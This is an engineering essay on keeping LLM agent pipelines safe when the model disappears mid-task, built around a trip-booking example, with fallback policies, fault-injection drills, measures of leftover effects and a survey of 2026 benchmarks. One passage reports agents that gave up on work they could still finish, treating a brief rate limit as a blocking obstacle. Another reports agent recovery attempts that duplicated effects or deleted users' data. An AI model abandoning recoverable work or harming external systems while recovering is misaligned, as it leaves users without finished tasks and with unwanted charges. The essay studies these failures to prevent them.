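Waiting stops being worthwhile when the saving drops below $5. This happens after about five and a half hours if the runtime has a tested fallback, and after about ten if it can only hand over. In the second case, the handover comes at eight in the morning, which leaves the traveller most of the day to answer. Using the 2.6-hour average from Wu's registry changes the two limits to roughly 3 and 13 hours, so a developer shouldn't rely on the exact figures. After an explicit notice, waiting saves almost nothing, and the runtime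 should switch or hand over immediately.

Undoing at once is a poor choice here because the hotel's $40 fee is the same at midnight as at 20:00. It becomes the best choice if the traveller values the trip at less than $830, which is what finishing would cost in lost refunds and car rental. Between $830 and $860, undoing is still better than handing over, because the gain from finishing would be less than the $30 of the traveller's time that handing over takes.

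The default action also has to change when the airline's deadline passes. Cancelling an unanswered trip costs $170 before that deadline and $590 after it, so the runtime should then keep both bookings and set a new decision time before the hotel's deadline on 1 July.

### A policy for each type of task

The same 404 can call for opposite responses. The examples from the previous section, together with the trip, might have these policies:

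| Task | Waiting limit in an outage | Fallback model | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip | 5 hours with a tested fallback, otherwise 10 | Refundable bookings only | Cancel before the airline's deadline; keep the bookings after it |
| Converting a shop's prices | None, because sales are paused | None | Finish or reverse by script |
| Server maintenance | None while the firewall is open | Only after the firewall is closed | Keep the firewall closed |
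| Drafting a document | Until somebody needs the draft | Any permitted model | Keep the draft |

A single policy for the whole pipeline would either leave the firewall open for five hours or cancel trips over a brief fault. AWS likewise recommends designing a separate fallback for each capability and setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure.

The developer has to write the policy before the task starts because it depends on things nobody can produce during a failure, including the saved cancellations, the fallback's test results and the traveller's consent to an automatic cancellation. The traveller also has to say in advance what the trip is worth.

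*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) shows how much such a choice can matter after a crash. By default, its design stops every action with an unknown outcome until an operator has settled it. This prevents silent duplicates but may take a long time. An operator can instead declare the action abandoned and allow a retry, which can repeat up to *k* effects if *k* calls were in flight at the crash. In Case B, *k* is 1, so the traveller risks one extra room. A third policy lets actions proceed even when the log can't record them, but then the design doesn't guarantee any limit on repeated effects.

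Putting the policy in the model's prompt is riskier than putting it in code. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents small jobs on a private GitLab installation and made some of their tool calls fail. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a neutral reminder or advice that included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the advice lowered the success rate from 65.7 to 57.4 per cent.

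In all 20 cases where only the agent with the neutral reminder succeeded, the obstacle was a rate limit of one or five seconds. The advised agents still had their tools but gave up without making another call. Gupta can't tell which part of the advice caused this, and two other models showed no clear effect. A later version of the advice, which also included what had already been executed, raised GPT-4o mini's successes from 142 to at least 161 out of 192. Stronger models solved nearly all the recoverable cases without that version. A timer in the runtime would have waited out a five-second limit with any model.

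### Removing the model on purpose

A policy may contain a mistake that shows up only when the model is gone. For example, the check that runs before the pipeline sends an email may itself call the missing model. Engineers look for such mistakes by *fault injection*, deliberately causing a failure. *Chaos engineering* applies the idea to whole systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random.

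For the trip, a developer can put a small proxy between the runtime and the provider that permanently blocks all requests for the model from a chosen call onwards. The proxy must also block requests from subordinate agents and recovery code, since those would fail in a real withdrawal too. The drill should use test systems for the airline and the hotel.

The trip takes five model calls. Removing the model at each one in three ways (a 404, repeated timeouts and a reply that breaks off partway) requires 15 runs. Case B adds 24 runs, because there are four actions and the table in the section on the intent log lists six moments when the runtime can crash around each one. In each of these runs, the model is still missing after the restart. The most important crashes come after the hotel has made the booking but before the runtime has recorded it.

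The developer also needs a clock that can jump forward, so that a drill can reach the airline's deadline without taking a day. Li's sandbox has one. It also lets delayed requests complete before it counts the effects, which matters because a delayed request may book a second room after the runtime has reported success.

A drill on one task at a time will miss some failures. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) ran 100 conversations at once and moved them to a second provider. Retries at fixed intervals kept exceeding that provider's rate limit, so the provider stayed unavailable. Adding exponential backoff with jitter ended the lockout. AWS also warns about recovery mechanisms that work separately but fail in combination. One drill should therefore remove the main model and the first fallback together.

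AWS's guide to automated recovery suggests chaos exercises every quarter, while AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly. A team should also repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the tools or the standing instructions.

### Inspecting the outside systems

After each run, the developer should compare the airline's and the hotel's records with what the traveller asked for. Searching the log for repeated calls is easier but misses a lot.

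Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often an agent's attempt to recover from a failure leaves harm behind. They studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its changes to simulated apps had taken effect. In 30 of the 143 cases with a clear outcome, the recovery attempt left harm behind. Weighted to represent the whole collection, the rate was about 25 per cent, with a confidence interval from 16 to 34 per cent. The agent repeated an effect in 20 of the 30 cases, deleted something the user had before in four, and made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, in six.

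Among the harmful cases in the sample, a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75 per cent of the duplicates but only 41 per cent of cases overall. The model was available throughout, and only 9 of the 200 sampled runs used models from 2026, so the 25 per cent is a poor forecast for a current fallback model. But a rule that looks for repeated calls cannot find a first-time deletion, whichever model is used.

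The researchers' inspection tool at first skipped large database tables, so it missed changes to shopping carts. They discovered this only by testing the tool on changes they knew about. A developer should test the drill the same way, by placing a stray hotel booking in the test system and checking that the drill reports it.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of what can go wrong. The first involves *residue*, meaning an abandoned task's external effects that nobody has completed or undone.

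| Measure | Definition | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Residue rate | Share of interrupted runs that end with residue | A hotel room without a flight after the default action has run |
| Duplicate effects | Number of effects beyond those the task required | A second room, even if the hotel later refunds it |
| Time to a safe state | Time from the loss of the model until the outside systems can be left unattended | How long the runtime takes to confirm both bookings and schedule the cancellation |
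| Success after handoff | Share of interrupted tasks that the fallback model finishes correctly, without duplicates | The right car for the right dates, and one email |

Li counts refunded duplicates too, since the customer was still charged twice. A run that never reaches a safe state belongs in the results as a failure, because leaving it out makes the average time look better than it should. In a separate set of 138 successful recoveries on Linux, Xu's runtime took a median of 0.28 seconds, and 95 per cent of recoveries took no more than 0.56 seconds. Those times cover restarting and looking up an action in a local test system. Checking with a real hotel would take longer, and having a person check would take longer still.

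Success after a handoff should be compared with success in uninterrupted runs, because a fallback model may simply be bad at the task. *UndoBench* (2026) scores an agent's competence at a task separately from its ability to recover. The handoff score should also exclude tasks that were already complete when the model was withdrawn.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) offers a useful design for choosing between responses. It starts from 12 saved failures and tries three responses to each (retrying, verifying and replacing the agent), with three models and eight repeats, for a total of 864 runs. It uses half the repeats to choose the best combination and the other half to measure it, because using the same repeats for both would make a lucky response look better than it is.

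A clean set of drills is weaker evidence than it seems. If residue occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 39 clean runs, the true rate could still be nearly 8 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. Repeats of the same trip are not fully independent, so they provide even weaker evidence.

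### Benchmarks of fault tolerance

Research on this subject is new. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (2025), a plan for a doctoral project, described chaos engineering on teams of language-model agents as largely unexplored. By late 2026 there were more than a dozen benchmarks, but most break the agent's tools.

Many of the faults used to test agents are brief. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault, but 75 per cent of the faults it injects are timeouts, server errors or rate limits. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also uses timeouts and rate limits, along with partial responses and tools whose expected inputs have changed. In *OccuBench* (2026), the average completion rate of nine leading models fell from 67.5 to 53.4 per cent when tools returned incomplete data without an error. Obvious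 errors lowered the rate less, because they prompted the models to retry.

A larger model doesn't necessarily handle faults better. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model in 1,350 combinations of agent design, task and fault. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, and the results suggest that error handling in the framework matters more than model size. This is encouraging for developers who have to fall back on a smaller model, though the study compared only one pair of models.

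Some benchmarks exclude half-finished work by design. For example, the four faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) never leave the environment partly changed. Others, including those of Li, Xu, Gupta, and Mohammadi and colleagues, interrupt actions around the moment they take effect and then inspect the result, which is the right way to test for half-finished work. But their faults don't make the model unavailable. Gupta states that AgentFaultBench injects no faults into the model provider, *UndoBench* handles provider errors outside the test, and Xu replayed model replies recorded beforehand.

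Some projects come closer to simulating a model's withdrawal. *MA-Mesh* (2026) stops selected agents in a team during a task to imitate crashes and network failures. *AgentChaos* (2026) tampers with the model's replies, either once or on every call. With persistent faults, one system's success rate fell by up to 62 percentage points. The tasks in *AgentChaos* are programming, mathematics and exam questions, so a failure leaves no bookings to clean up. In the AgentChaos package's own example, the agent receives the error as the text of a reply, whereas a withdrawn model returns no reply.

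Pandey and Singh's benchmark comes closest to testing a handoff. It makes the provider fail at a chosen turn of a conversation, then asks the second model about a fact mentioned earlier. The second model knew the answer in 99.2 per cent of 750 switches when it received the whole conversation, and almost never when it received only the last message. This gap was inevitable because the last message didn't contain the fact. The benchmark doesn't check outside systems.

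| Work | Faults affect the model's replies | The loss can be permanent | Checks effects on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | No | No | Yes |
| Li | No | No | Yes |
| Xu | No | No | Yes |
| *AgentChaos* | Yes | Yes, with persistent faults | No |
| Pandey and Singh | Yes | No, one failure at a chosen turn | No |

No published benchmark appears to remove the model permanently mid-task and then check what remains in the outside systems. A developer could build one by combining persistent faults like those in *AgentChaos* with a sandbox like Li's, which keeps its own record of every charge, email and social media post.
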